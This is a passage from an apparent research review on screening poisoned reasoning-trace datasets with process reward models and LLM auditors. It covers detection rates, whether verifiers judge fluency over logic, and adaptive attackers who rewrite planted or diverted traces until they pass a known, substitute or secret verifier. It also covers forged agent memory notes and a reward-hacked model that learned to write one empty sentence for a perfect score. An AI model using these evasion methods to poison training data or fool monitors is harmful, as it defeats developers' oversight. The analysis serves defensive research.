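The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. A feature scores 0.5 if it is equally active on both kinds of text, and 1 if it is active only on text from reasoning models. They found 50 features that consistently scored above 0.7 and confirmed them on held-out comparisons. Ten responded to mathematical content, such as the words "remainder" and "slope". The other 40 responded to whitespace, special characters, punctuation and other details of presentation.

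This evidence does not establish that the PRM judges style over mathematics. The search was for features that distinguish two kinds of text, and formatting is one of the most obvious differences between them, so another language model reading the same text might well show the same pattern. A direct test would remove the formatting, or switch off those features, and see whether the PRM's scores change. Dontsov and colleagues did not report such a test, and they acknowledge that they examined a single PRM, lacked access to its full training data and had to interpret the features by hand. Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording a correct solution barely changes a PRM's score, which suggests that style is not the whole explanation.

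Whatever the cause, a cut-off that works on ProcessBench may behave quite differently on public reasoning datasets, because reasoning models write most of them. Some, such as s1K, also include subjects other than mathematics, which adds to the uncertainty. *VersaPRM* shows that existing PRMs, trained mostly on mathematics, perform poorly in other domains. *ContextPRM* attributes this to scarce training data outside mathematics and to PRMs learning facts about one subject. Its PRM instead learns whether each step follows coherently from the ones before, which might carry over better and is closer to what a screen for planted content needs.

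### What the screen leaves behind

Suppose a share *p* of a dataset is poisoned, and a screen with detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f* discards everything it flags. The poisoned share afterwards is

p′ = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Screening multiplies the ratio of poisoned to clean traces by (1 − d) / (1 − f). The table shows the results for the rates measured in the two direct tests. The top four rows are calculated for a dataset of 1,000 traces, 10 of them poisoned, and the bottom three for 1,000 clean traces plus 210 poisoned ones.

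| Screen and poison | Detection rate | False positive rate | Poisoned traces dropped | Clean traces dropped | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, strict threshold | 4% | 2% | 0.4 | 20 | 1% → 0.98% |
| Gemini, looser, merged | 18% | 14% | 2 | 139 | 1% → 0.95% |
| Gemini, looser, concatenated | 41% | 14% | 4 | 139 | 1% → 0.69% |
| Perplexity filter | 15% | 18% | 1.5 | 178 | 1% → 1.04% |
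| DeepSeek-R1, intervals | 63.8% | 43.9% | 134 | 439 | 17.4% → 11.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, subsequences | 66.8% | 43.9% | 140 | 439 | 17.4% → 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, number products | 98.6% | 43.9% | 207 | 439 | 17.4% → 0.5% |

With merged traces, Gemini discards about 77 clean traces for every poisoned one, and the poisoned share of the dataset barely falls. The perplexity filter raises it slightly. Discarding clean traces increases the poisoned share, so a screen with more false positives must catch more of the poison just to keep the share from rising. To halve a 1% share, a screen needs to catch about 57% of the poison if it flags 14% of clean traces, and about 72% if it flags 43.9%. False positives have little effect on the poisoned share only when the screen catches nearly all the poison, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the number products.

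### The cost of reading

At 45 seconds a call, DeepSeek-R1 would take about 15 hours to read the 1,210 traces in the largest poisoned dataset one after another. Foerster and colleagues trained a model on that dataset in about five hours, using eight Nvidia A100 processors.

The price of an audit depends on the number of tokens. Auditing the 1.2 million examples in the third OpenThoughts release once, at 4,096 to 20,000 tokens per trace, means reading 5 to 24 billion tokens, plus generating whatever the auditor writes before its verdict. R-PRM's ten analyses per step would come to 2,000 for a 200-step trace.

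Still, a developer pays for a dataset screen only once. Foerster and colleagues compare such screening with Chain-of-Scrutiny, a defence that checks a model's reasoning after training. They report that Chain-of-Scrutiny detects 80% to 90% of backdoors but adds two calls to every query, which triples the cost and the delay for as long as the model is in use.

Human review of the flagged traces would save the clean ones, but there are many to read. In the intervals test, DeepSeek-R1's rates imply 573 flagged traces out of 1,210. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and a reviewer reads 240 words a minute, reading them would take between 120 and 600 hours, though mathematics takes longer.

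### What the discarded traces were worth

The harm to the trained model depends on how many traces the developer has and which ones the screen removes. The evidence on this is indirect. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, a random 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts' 1.2 million were enough for fine-tuning, so a developer who trains on that many already leaves out 92% of the data. If the screen drops 14% of the sample, or even 44%, the developer can replace the dropped examples from the unused data. s1K has only 1,000 samples, so the developer would have no spare ones to add, and a screen with DeepSeek-R1's false positive rate would leave about 561.

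Screens discard some kinds of clean traces more often than others. Suppose half of a dataset's traces solve problems like those in GSM8K and half solve harder problems like those in Omni-MATH. If every trace is sound, screening with Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM lowers the share of hard problems from 50% to 46%, and screening with Skywork's lowers it to 34%. The minimum rule also discards long traces more often than short ones. The remaining data is therefore easier and shorter than the original, with fewer examples of a model noticing its own mistake. If the small-model results on training with corrected mistakes hold for larger models, those examples are among the most useful to keep.

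Better quality is unlikely to make up for the lost traces, since none of Guha and colleagues' filters significantly improved the trained model.

A developer can avoid losing samples by keeping the question and answer of each flagged trace and having a trusted model write a new trace. Each false positive then requires one extra generation. Gemini's looser threshold flags about 140 traces in a set of 1,000, and replacing them takes little compute. At DeepSeek-R1's false positive rate, a dataset of 1.2 million would need more than 500,000 new traces, which removes much of the reason for downloading it.

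## Whether step verifiers judge logic or fluent form

A PRM may give a sound solution a high score because the logic is valid, or only because the text looks like careful mathematics. Benchmarks of ordinary errors don't separate these explanations very well, because weak reasoning often shows in the wording too. The difference matters when screening a dataset because language models write poisoned traces fluently, so a PRM that responded only to fluent form would pass nearly all of them. Researchers test for this by editing either the wording or the logic of a solution while keeping the other fixed, and checking whether the score changes.

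### Rewording a solution and breaking it

Tiwari and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, PRM-BiasBench, by having GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. They scored each solution before and after the edit with two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Qwen's and Skywork's, and recorded the change:

ΔR = R(edited solution) − R(original solution)

*R* ranges from 0 to 1. For Qwen's PRM it is the lowest step score, and for Skywork's it is the last step's score. The first four edits in the table preserve the reasoning, and the last four break it or remove the question.

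| Edit | Mean change, Qwen | Mean change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Cut words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pair the solution with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

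The top half of the table is weak evidence that PRMs judge logic, because GPT-4o's rewordings are as fluent as the originals and a PRM that detected only fluency would ignore them too. The bottom half is a better test because the broken solutions also read fluently, so such a PRM would leave their scores unchanged. Qwen's PRM cut its score by 0.85 on average when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, so it responds to more than style.

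Skywork's PRM reacted much less, partly because its score estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer. One of the sample edits inserts into a solution to a remainder problem the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, and the solution then continues as before. If the rest of the calculation doesn't use the assumption, the answer is still right and the score should stay high, as it would for a clean-label poison with a false step.

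Even Qwen's PRM misses some of these edits. Tiwari and colleagues report that when assumptions were added, many solutions lost the whole point, but a substantial group lost almost nothing. If every solution had lost either 1 or 0, the mean change of −0.78 would imply that 22% lost nothing.

Some of those 22% may not be real misses. GPT-4o checked whether each edit did what it should, and the researchers inspected by hand only the pairs whose score moved by more than 0.5. A harmless edit that GPT-4o wrongly approved as a corruption would leave the score unchanged and stay in the benchmark.

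### Whether the PRM uses the question

Pairing a solution with an unrelated question is the edit closest to a diverted trace, but the paper gives two conflicting accounts of the result. According to the text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalised the mismatch, with scores most often falling by about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly kept its high scores. In the summary statistics, Qwen's PRM reacted more strongly than Skywork's, with a mean change of 0.32 against 0.20. Given Skywork's mean of −0.20 and reported standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more, so the two accounts can't both describe the same data. A developer who plans to rely on either PRM should rerun this part of the benchmark, which Tiwari and colleagues have released.

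Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had already run similar tests on Skywork's PRMs and on two reward models from the RLHFlow project. Deleting the question changed the scores least, replacing it with an unrelated question changed them moderately, and changing its numbers changed them most, especially on grade-school problems. Deleting half of the steps, or everything except the final answer, also changed the scores considerably. They conclude that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it follows from the question.

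The reward models also picked the best of eight solutions from a small Llama model. Accuracy is the share of correct picks, averaged over four benchmarks. The results below are for RLHFlow's PRM.

| How the solution was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Single solution, no PRM | 24.8% |
| PRM with the question | 33.0% |
| PRM without the question | 31.1% |
| PRM with an unrelated question | 23.2% |

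These results reflect better on the PRM than Xu and colleagues' conclusion does. A perfect verifier given an unrelated question would reject all eight solutions equally and pick one at random, which would give about 25%. The drop to 23.2% is therefore what we would expect from a verifier that used the question. The small loss from deleting the question could be because a written solution repeats most of the information needed to check it. For example, a reader can check "17 × 6 = 102" and "102 + 40 = 142" without knowing that the problem is about pens.

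A verifier that judges consistency would still detect diversions poorly, because each half of a diverted trace is internally consistent. The number problems that Foerster and colleagues linked also share the same *x* and division by 1,000, so a diversion between them would not produce the clash of numbers that PRMs detect best. Both studies changed the whole question, and neither tested a solution that starts on the right problem and then leaves it. If a complete mismatch lowers a solution's score by only 0.2 to 0.3 on average, a partial one may lower it less.

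### Changes that leave a solution correct

A screen needs to score sound traces consistently across writing styles, or its cut-off will be stricter for some styles than for others. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five PRMs for this consistency, along with a general 8-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to act as a critic. A larger Llama model wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems, and the team kept 4,687 of the 5,000.

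For half of the solutions, the same model introduced an error near the middle, such as a flipped sign, and followed it through to a wrong answer. These changes could have made the bad solutions recognizable by their style, so the researchers read 200 of the altered solutions. All 200 reached a wrong answer because of the inserted error, and 98% kept the tone and format of the original.

They then changed the solutions in three ways that shouldn't affect correctness. One adds steps that restate what the solution has already established. Another reorders steps where the argument allows it, so the price of ink might come before the price of paper but the total still comes last. The third adds confident wording such as "clearly". For each PRM, they measured the correlation between score and correctness before and after the changes, and the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%.

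| Model | Correlation before | After restating | After reordering | Scores raised by restating | Scores raised by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.253 | 0.229 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.345 | 0.399 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.364 | 0.297 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math PRM | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.346 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | 0.159 | 0.114 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
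| Llama critic | 0.340 | 0.330 | 0.326 | | |

Confident wording had little effect. It lowered no model's correlation by more than 0.02, although it raised 13.9% of the scores from Qwen's PRM. RLHFlow's PRM looks robust only because its scores were almost unrelated to correctness even before the wording changed.

Shihab and colleagues give the first column of figures less attention than it deserves. Half of these solutions contain a mathematical error and end in a wrong answer. The best correlation is 0.434, so the score accounts for at most about 19% of the variation in correctness. An answer check would sort the same solutions almost perfectly, because the researchers defined correctness by the final answer.

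The weak correlations may owe something to how the researchers combined the step scores. They used the plain average for every PRM, including Qwen's, whose developers recommend the minimum or the product. Under the average, the effect of adding steps is simple arithmetic. If a solution has *k* steps with mean score *r̄*, and somebody adds *m* steps with mean score *r̄_ins*, the average changes by

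[m / (k + m)] · (r̄_ins − r̄).

A trace's average score rises whenever the added steps score above the existing average. In the pens problem, the trace with the false step 17 × 6 = 112 had five invented scores averaging 0.77. Adding five restatements at 0.95 each would raise the average to 0.86, which counts as inflation here, but leave the minimum at 0.08. Under the minimum rule, added steps can raise the score only by changing the scores of the original steps. The 47.6% for Qwen's PRM is therefore a good reason not to average step scores, but weaker evidence about the PRM itself.

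Part of the effect of reordering may also be legitimate. Math-Shepherd learned from rollouts, and Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, so their score at any point depends on how much of the solution is already done. Moving a decisive step to the front raises every estimate after it, and this is not an error. Annotators who checked a sample of 500 changed solutions also found that 11.3% of the reorderings had broken something. The researchers removed those cases, but a few probably remain among the unchecked solutions, and those should score lower.

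Other evidence on reordering is less reassuring. Shihab and colleagues prove that if a change adds random noise to the scores, unrelated to correctness, the correlation shrinks by the factor

σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²),

where σ_S² is the variance of the original scores and σ_η² is the variance of the noise. They say that Math-Shepherd's results fit this. But noise alone could cut the correlation from 0.381 to 0.229 only if its variance were about 1.8 times that of the original scores. They also report that reordering moved the scores of corrupted solutions upwards while those of correct ones stayed roughly in place. That shift is related to correctness, so the theorem doesn't cover it. For a screen it is worse than noise, because the flawed solutions gain the most.

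### Defences and their false alarms

Shihab and colleagues tried three simple defences on Math-Shepherd, using 1,000 unaltered solutions to set the thresholds. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate.

| Defence | Restated steps | Reordered steps |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lower of the PRM's and a critic's score | 19% / 5% | 34% / 6% |
| Subtract a penalty for each step | 13% / 4% | 22% / 5% |
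| Flag scores outside the range of sound solutions | 0% / 1% | 0% / 1% |

The last defence failed because the altered solutions score within the normal range. The first defence did best, but in a set of 1,000 traces with 10 reordered ones, it would catch about three of the 10 and discard 59 clean traces.

A developer could not run the two better defences on a downloaded dataset. As Shihab and colleagues define them, both flag a solution if its new score exceeds the original's score by more than 10%, and the developer does not have the original. A developer who had it could find every altered trace by comparing the two files. Only the idea of combining a PRM with a critic could be applied here, and it would have to be tested again with a fixed cut-off.

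### Right answers with broken reasoning

All the corrupted solutions in *EST-PRM* end in wrong answers. The closest test of flaws behind right answers comes from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, in which Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) made 1,001 flawed versions of sound solutions to school and competition problems, all still ending in the expected answer. Some versions have their steps in random order, some lack an essential step, and in others the question is missing a fact that the solution uses. The rest are circular solutions, which Gemini 3 Flash rewrote to assert the answer at length without deriving it.

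Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, with the minimum rule and a cut-off of 0.5, flagged 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. It also flagged 20.7% of sound solutions. Sun and colleagues ran three other judges on the same data: Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM; GenPRM, which writes a critique of each paragraph; and Jev, which grades the whole solution at once. All three caught fewer of the flawed solutions with right answers, as few as 41.6%, and raised fewer false alarms. Qwen's smaller PRM may just have been the strictest of the four.

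The breakdown by type is evidence against the idea that PRMs respond only to fluent form. Circular solutions are fluent but empty. One, for example, cites two invented principles and a "law" to explain why Jeff has 20 trucks. A PRM that judged reasoning by how it sounds should accept these most readily, but Qwen's PRM caught 91% of them. It did worst on solutions with a missing step, catching 49%. This weakness matters less for poisoned data, because valid traces often skip steps and an attacker has more reason to add text than to remove it.

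For the solutions the PRM missed, its lowest score stayed above 0.8 on average to the end, as it did for sound solutions. A stricter cut-off would therefore catch few of the missed solutions without also rejecting a lot of good data.

Sun and colleagues gave the same solutions to nine general reasoning models, with a marking scheme and examples. OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of the flawed solutions that had right answers, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best, caught 83.4%. All nine gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, so the strongest general model beat the PRM both at catching flawed solutions and at passing sound ones. People with at least a secondary education caught 74.5% on an easier subset.

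The models' written reasoning suggests that they often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched and then excused flaws in the steps. In four open models, the researchers replaced the internal activations at a correct final answer with those from a wrong one, and the verdict changed in a substantial share of cases. An attacker who keeps the final answer correct benefits from this bias without doing anything else. Removing the answer before the audit might reduce the bias, but this is untested, and a long trace usually states its answer several times.

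A few of the apparent failures are debatable. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to the solution about Jeff's trucks, and Sun and colleagues object that it credited the solution with an equation that isn't there. But the solution's inflated wording does include the claim that the number of trucks and its double must add up to 60, which a generous marker could accept.

### Text optimised for a high score

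The strongest evidence that step verifiers judge fluent form comes from deliberate attempts to raise a PRM's score. Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to AIME problems and used the PRM's gradients to search for a string of extra tokens that would raise the average score. They then added the string to eight solutions not used in the search.

| PRM | Score with no added tokens | Best score with added tokens | New solutions, before → with 100 tokens |
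|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.352 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The attack broke the smallest PRM completely. The string that worked was mostly connecting words and formatting, and it still worked after small changes. The researchers put it at the end of the solution, and Skywork scores a solution by its last step, so the string in effect determined the score. If the score were instead the lowest step score, the flawed steps would presumably still have pulled it down.

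Judging by the two Skywork models, larger size seems to help. Tiwari and colleagues also say that Qwen's PRM resisted the attack entirely, and they credit the minimum rule. That claim is weaker because the search may simply have failed. It was supposed to raise the score, but the final score was lower than the solutions' starting score. The search also inserted its tokens between the question and the solution, where any insertion might lower the score. With eight solutions per set, chance also plays a large part, and the starting score of Qwen's PRM was 0.658 on one set and 0.287 on the other.

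The other experiment used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 AIME problems. The training rewarded solutions for higher PRM scores and gave no reward for correct answers. With Skywork's small PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never passed 3–4%. With Qwen's PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no mistake. The paper's headline combines the near-perfect reward from the Qwen PRM run with the accuracy below 4% from the Skywork run.

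Accuracy was near zero before training because these problems are too hard for such a small model. The experiment shows that the PRMs' rewards did not reflect the model's lack of progress, but it doesn't show that training on them would worsen a model that could solve the problems.

To measure how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had the trained model's solutions to the 2025 problems reworded. The score rose from 0.246 for the untrained model to 0.641 after training, then fell to 0.472 after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% can't be better reasoning in any useful sense, since the answers stayed wrong. These figures apply only to Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM.

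In the earlier test, rewording had almost no effect on scores, with a mean change of −0.02 for the larger Skywork PRM. The two results are compatible because solutions that training has pushed towards a high score depend on particular phrases for that score, unlike ordinary solutions. An attacker's solutions will be of the ordinary kind unless the attacker checks drafts against a PRM, in which case their scores may also depend on particular phrases.

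### Whether the PRMs are "fluency detectors"

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs "function as fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". An earlier version of their paper, from 2025, said that PRMs are generally robust to superficial edits but can overlook logical errors in fluent text. That milder claim fits their data better. The stronger one is nearly true of Skywork's smallest PRM, but it is hard to reconcile with the results for Qwen's PRM, which gave much lower scores to mismatched numbers and unfounded assumptions and caught 91% of circular solutions.

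Another explanation for the missed errors is that PRMs are lenient. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that human labellers marked 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K as correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. Training on individual steps from such data biases a model toward accepting steps. On PRMBench, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM accepted 95.4% of sound steps and caught 30.7% of wrong ones. GenPRM was too strict, accepting 52.3% of sound steps and catching 73.9% of wrong ones.

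Lenient PRMs and fluency detectors both accept plausible nonsense, but developers can reduce a PRM's leniency. Agrawal and colleagues trained a PRM to rank pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that could follow the same earlier text. They made extra wrong examples by taking a later step from the same solution and placing it too early. The share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%. The misplaced steps are relevant to screening because, like planted steps, they may be true and wrong only in that position. However, they all came from the solution they were inserted into, so the PRM was never trained on a step about another subject.

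Leniency also seems to matter when a model is trained against a verifier. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks about access rules, where software can compute whether each reason is valid. Verifiers that erred towards approval rewarded bad reasoning, while those that erred towards rejection only weakened the training signal. The quantitative results come from one small model and one family of tasks, and some of the constants did not carry over to another set-up.

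The studies also leave out most of the newer verifiers. The three PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues tested and the PRMs in *EST-PRM* all output a score directly. Neither study includes the generative verifiers R-PRM or *ScalePRM*. GenPRM, which is also generative, did no better than Qwen's PRM on flaws in solutions with right answers, so writing a critique is not enough by itself. The Llama critic in *EST-PRM* barely reacted to restating and reordering, which would help keep false alarms steady, but it started out less accurate than most of the PRMs.

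### What carries over to a poisoned dataset

None of these researchers designed a poisoning attack or trained a model on the altered solutions, so what their results imply for a dataset screen has to be inferred from the edit that most resembles each kind of poisoned step.

| Poisoned step | Nearest edit | Result | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False step that leaves the answer correct | Unfounded assumption | Large drop for Qwen's PRM, small for Skywork's | The edits were not chosen to change a model's behaviour |
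| Diversion | Unrelated question | Moderate average drop, with conflicting details | A diverted trace starts on the right problem |
| Planted step | Extra words or restated steps | No drop, or a rise if the developer averages | The extra text repeated the solution's own content |

In the best case for a screen, shown in the first row, a PRM that scores correctness and uses the minimum rule should catch a good share of crude false steps, even when the answer is right. The 67.8% detection rate that Sun and colleagues measured is probably the most realistic figure available, with a false positive rate of 20.7% on short solutions. In a set of 1,000 traces with 10 poisoned, those rates would remove about seven poisoned traces and 205 clean ones.

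The last row is the most uncertain. The PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues tested ignore extra words, which helps to limit false alarms, but they might also ignore a product recommendation because it adds nothing to the mathematics. The change of subject might still affect their scores, since a mismatched question affects them somewhat, but nobody has inserted a true, irrelevant sentence into a solution and recorded the score.

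## Poisons written to pass a known verifier

All the detection rates so far come from fixed poisons. Foerster and colleagues wrote their diverted traces before running DeepSeek-R1 over them, and Chaudhari and colleagues do not report choosing their planted traces by Gemini's scores. A real attacker who can run the screen would probably write spare traces, check them and publish only the ones that pass. A poison written or selected with knowledge of the screen is called adaptive. Against an adaptive attacker, the detection rate on a fixed poison mainly determines how many spare traces the attacker has to write.

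### Keeping only the drafts that pass

If a screen flags a share *d* of an attacker's drafts, the attacker needs on average *k* / (1 − *d*) drafts to get *k* that pass. The textbook attack needed ten poisoned traces. At its looser threshold, Gemini flagged 18% of merged traces, so an attacker needs 10 / 0.82, or about 12 drafts. Gemini flagged 41% of concatenated traces, which raises the number to about 17. The table applies the same formula to other rates given earlier.

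| Screen | Poison or fault | Detection rate | Drafts for ten that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Planted content, merged | 18% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Planted content, concatenated | 41% | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Diversions between interval problems | 63.8% | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Flawed solutions with right answers | 67.8% | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Flawed solutions with right answers | 83.4% | 60 |
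| DeepSeek-R1 | Diversions between number products | 98.6% | 714 |

The attacker's work grows slowly with the detection rate. A screen that catches 90% of drafts makes the attacker write ten times as many, and each draft takes only a few calls to a language model. Only the last row seems to require much work, and its estimate is based on just three of 210 traces passing, so the true number of drafts could be anywhere from about 240 to more than 3,000. That attack also used 210 poisoned samples at its strongest. Getting that many past the screen at the same pass rate would take 15,000 drafts, and DeepSeek-R1 would need about five days to check them one at a time.

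Screening can also be counterproductive when the poisons were selected to pass the verifier. In a set of 1,000 traces with ten such poisons, Gemini at the looser threshold would flag none of the poisons and discard 14% of the clean traces, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 1.16%.

These numbers assume that the developer uses the same auditor with the same instructions, that a trace gets the same score every time, and that the attacker knows the threshold. They also assume that each new draft has the same chance of passing.

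The second assumption is doubtful for language models, whose output varies between runs. Choosing merged drafts by an earlier run helps the attacker only if some drafts are more likely to be flagged than others, which is probably the case. Suppose that 80% of drafts have a 5% chance of a flag on any run and the other 20% have a 70% chance, for an average of 18%. If the attacker keeps the drafts that pass once, the developer's run will flag about 10% of them. If the attacker keeps only drafts that pass three times, it will flag about 5.5%, and the attacker needs only 14 or 15 attempts to get ten such drafts. If the developer averages several runs to get steadier scores, the attacker can also predict the developer's result more reliably.

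Hiding the rejection threshold from the attacker doesn't help much. The attacker can score some clean traces with the same verifier and keep only the poisoned drafts that score at least as well as the median clean trace. The developer could then catch them only by setting a threshold that also discards about half of the clean data.

The assumption that every draft has the same chance of passing matters more. A draft may fail because of a phrase the attacker can rewrite, or because of something the poison needs. If every draft has to claim that factorials and Fibonacci numbers are interchangeable, a verifier that reliably recognises the claim as false will reject them all, however many the attacker writes.

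### What a passing poison still has to do

A poisoned trace that passes the verifier is useful to the attacker only if the sample keeps its correct answer and the trace still changes the trained model. The attacker can easily keep the answer correct by discarding any draft that changes it.

The effect on the model is harder to check because it depends on the whole set of poisoned traces, so the attacker has to train a model to measure it. This is practical for a dataset the size of s1K. Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned their 14-billion-parameter model in three hours and 20 minutes on four Nvidia H100 processors and evaluated it in about an hour on two, or roughly 15 processor-hours in total. But the attacker doesn't know which model other people will train, and the attack worked less well on smaller models.

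Selection might also weaken the poison. A screen is most likely to pass the drafts where the planted content is least conspicuous, and a model may learn less from one brief mention of a textbook than from several. The evidence is mixed. Merged traces were harder to catch than concatenated ones and at least as effective, but among the diversions, the easiest to catch worked best. If selection did weaken the traces, the attacker could add more. Getting 20 merged traces past the screen would take about 24 drafts, but would raise the poisoned share of s1K to 2%.

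In *Phantom Transfer*, a hidden-sentiment attack on short general answers, Draganov and colleagues filtered their poisoned data with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini. The model rated each sample three times, and they discarded the sample if any rating was above zero. A defence that used the same model still removed a few samples from the pro-UK data, including a list of things people forget for a party that mentioned "bin liners", a British term, but the sentiment survived. They also trained a classifier on labelled examples of clean data and four kinds of poison, and it identified the right category about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

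The preselection was part of the original attack, so the experiment does not show how much it added.

### Attackers who rewrite until they pass

An attacker can also use the screen's verdicts to revise a draft. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tests this on software agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks and keep notes on what they have done. The attacker forges a note, such as one saying that a source has already been processed, so that the agent skips the work. A filter called SENTINEL checks the notes for suspicious wording. A language model that knew how the filter worked acted as the attacker and searched until it had ten notes that both passed the filter and fooled the agent. The attack succeeded as often as it did with no filter, and one batch of eight notes was enough to break every model tested.

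The notes that passed were ordinary English sentences, and a filter that rejected them would also have rejected the agents' genuine notes. A sentence recommending a VPN in a trace about network security would pose the same problem. The researchers' defence ignores the wording and checks whether the work took place. That works for an agent's notes because software can record the agent's actions, but a reasoning trace has no such record to check.

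Guo and colleagues ran the most relevant test on a step verifier as part of their work on the TraceGuard firewall. They used Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to rewrite faulty traces, with up to 20 attempts per trace. Each rewrite had to keep the question, the wrong target answer, the type of attack, and the number and order of steps. The attacker saw only the final verdict, benign or backdoor, and succeeded if the verifier passed a trace that still contained the violation. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded within 20 attempts.

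| Verifier | Before TraceGuard training | After TraceGuard training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.0% | 37.9% |

Training helped a great deal, but an attacker who needs ten passing traces could get them from about 38 starting traces against the better verifier, using at most about 750 queries. The choice of starting traces also favoured the verifiers, because Guo and colleagues used only traces that both versions of a verifier had audited perfectly before any rewriting. This excluded traces that would have passed unchanged.

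Against the trained Llama verifier, the attacker's success stopped rising after the eighth of twenty queries. Some traces must be much harder to disguise than others, because if every rewrite had the same chance of passing, more traces would have got through in the last twelve queries. An attacker who needs only ten traces can drop the hard ones and try others.

An attacker with access to the verifier's gradients succeeded on only 1.1% to 2.2% of traces against the trained verifiers and on 34.4% to 47.8% against the untrained ones. Despite having more information, it did worse than the attacker that used a language model to rewrite traces, probably because gradient search was a less effective way to disguise them. The low rates therefore don't show that a public verifier is safe.

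These traces led to wrong answers, and nobody trained a model on the rewritten versions. Evasion should be easier for a clean-label attacker, who has no wrong conclusion to justify, but it could also be harder, because the attacker has to keep whatever text influences the trained model. No published work on poisoned reasoning data appears to have measured both how often poisons adapted to the screen pass it and how those that pass affect a model trained on them.

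### Keeping the verifier secret

To test poisons against a screen, an attacker needs access to something like it. Anyone can download the Qwen and Skywork PRMs and see their score for every step. Those scores show an attacker which sentence to rewrite, which Guo and colleagues' attacker had to guess. Gemini is available to anyone who pays for it, and Chaudhari and colleagues published the instructions they gave it.

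A developer could instead train a private verifier, or keep the choice of auditor and instructions secret. Secrecy suits a dataset screen because the screen runs on the developer's own computers and the attacker never sees its verdicts, whereas a firewall on a public service reveals a little information with every answer it blocks. But outside researchers can't test a secret verifier, so its developer has to find the weaknesses alone.

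Against a secret verifier, the attacker has to rehearse on a substitute. How well this works depends on how often the two verifiers flag the same traces. Suppose the substitute flags a share *d_A* of the attacker's drafts, the secret verifier flags *d_B*, and both flag *d_AB*. If the attacker publishes only what the substitute passes, the secret verifier will flag

(d_B − d_AB) / (1 − d_A)

of the published poison. If each flags 41% of drafts and they agree on 30%, that is 0.11 / 0.59, or about 19%. If their verdicts are independent, the rate stays at 41% and the rehearsal achieves nothing. If the substitute flags everything that the secret verifier would, the rate falls to zero.

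The best evidence on how much verifiers' weaknesses overlap comes from reward models that score whole answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write bad answers that a target model would rate highly. Because they had no automatic way to tell that an answer was bad, they used a second reward model's low opinion of it as a proxy. With *R_1* as the target's score, *R_2* as the second model's score and *T* as the target's average score for normal answers to the same prompt, the attacker's reward was

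R_adv = R_1 − λR_2 if R_1 > T, and R_1 − C otherwise.

The constant *C* keeps the second case below the first, so the attacker must get a good score from the target before anything else counts. The weight *λ* was between 8 and 12. The method, Adv-RM, succeeds on a prompt if the target scores the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but a judge prefers the ordinary one.

| Target reward model | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge | Example of what got a high score |
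|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | Text without punctuation |

A small model found reliable weaknesses in reward models up to about 40 times its size, though the judges disagreed widely about one of them. The weaknesses differed between targets. Attacks transferred weakly in some cases involving the Skywork model, but not between the two Nemotron models.

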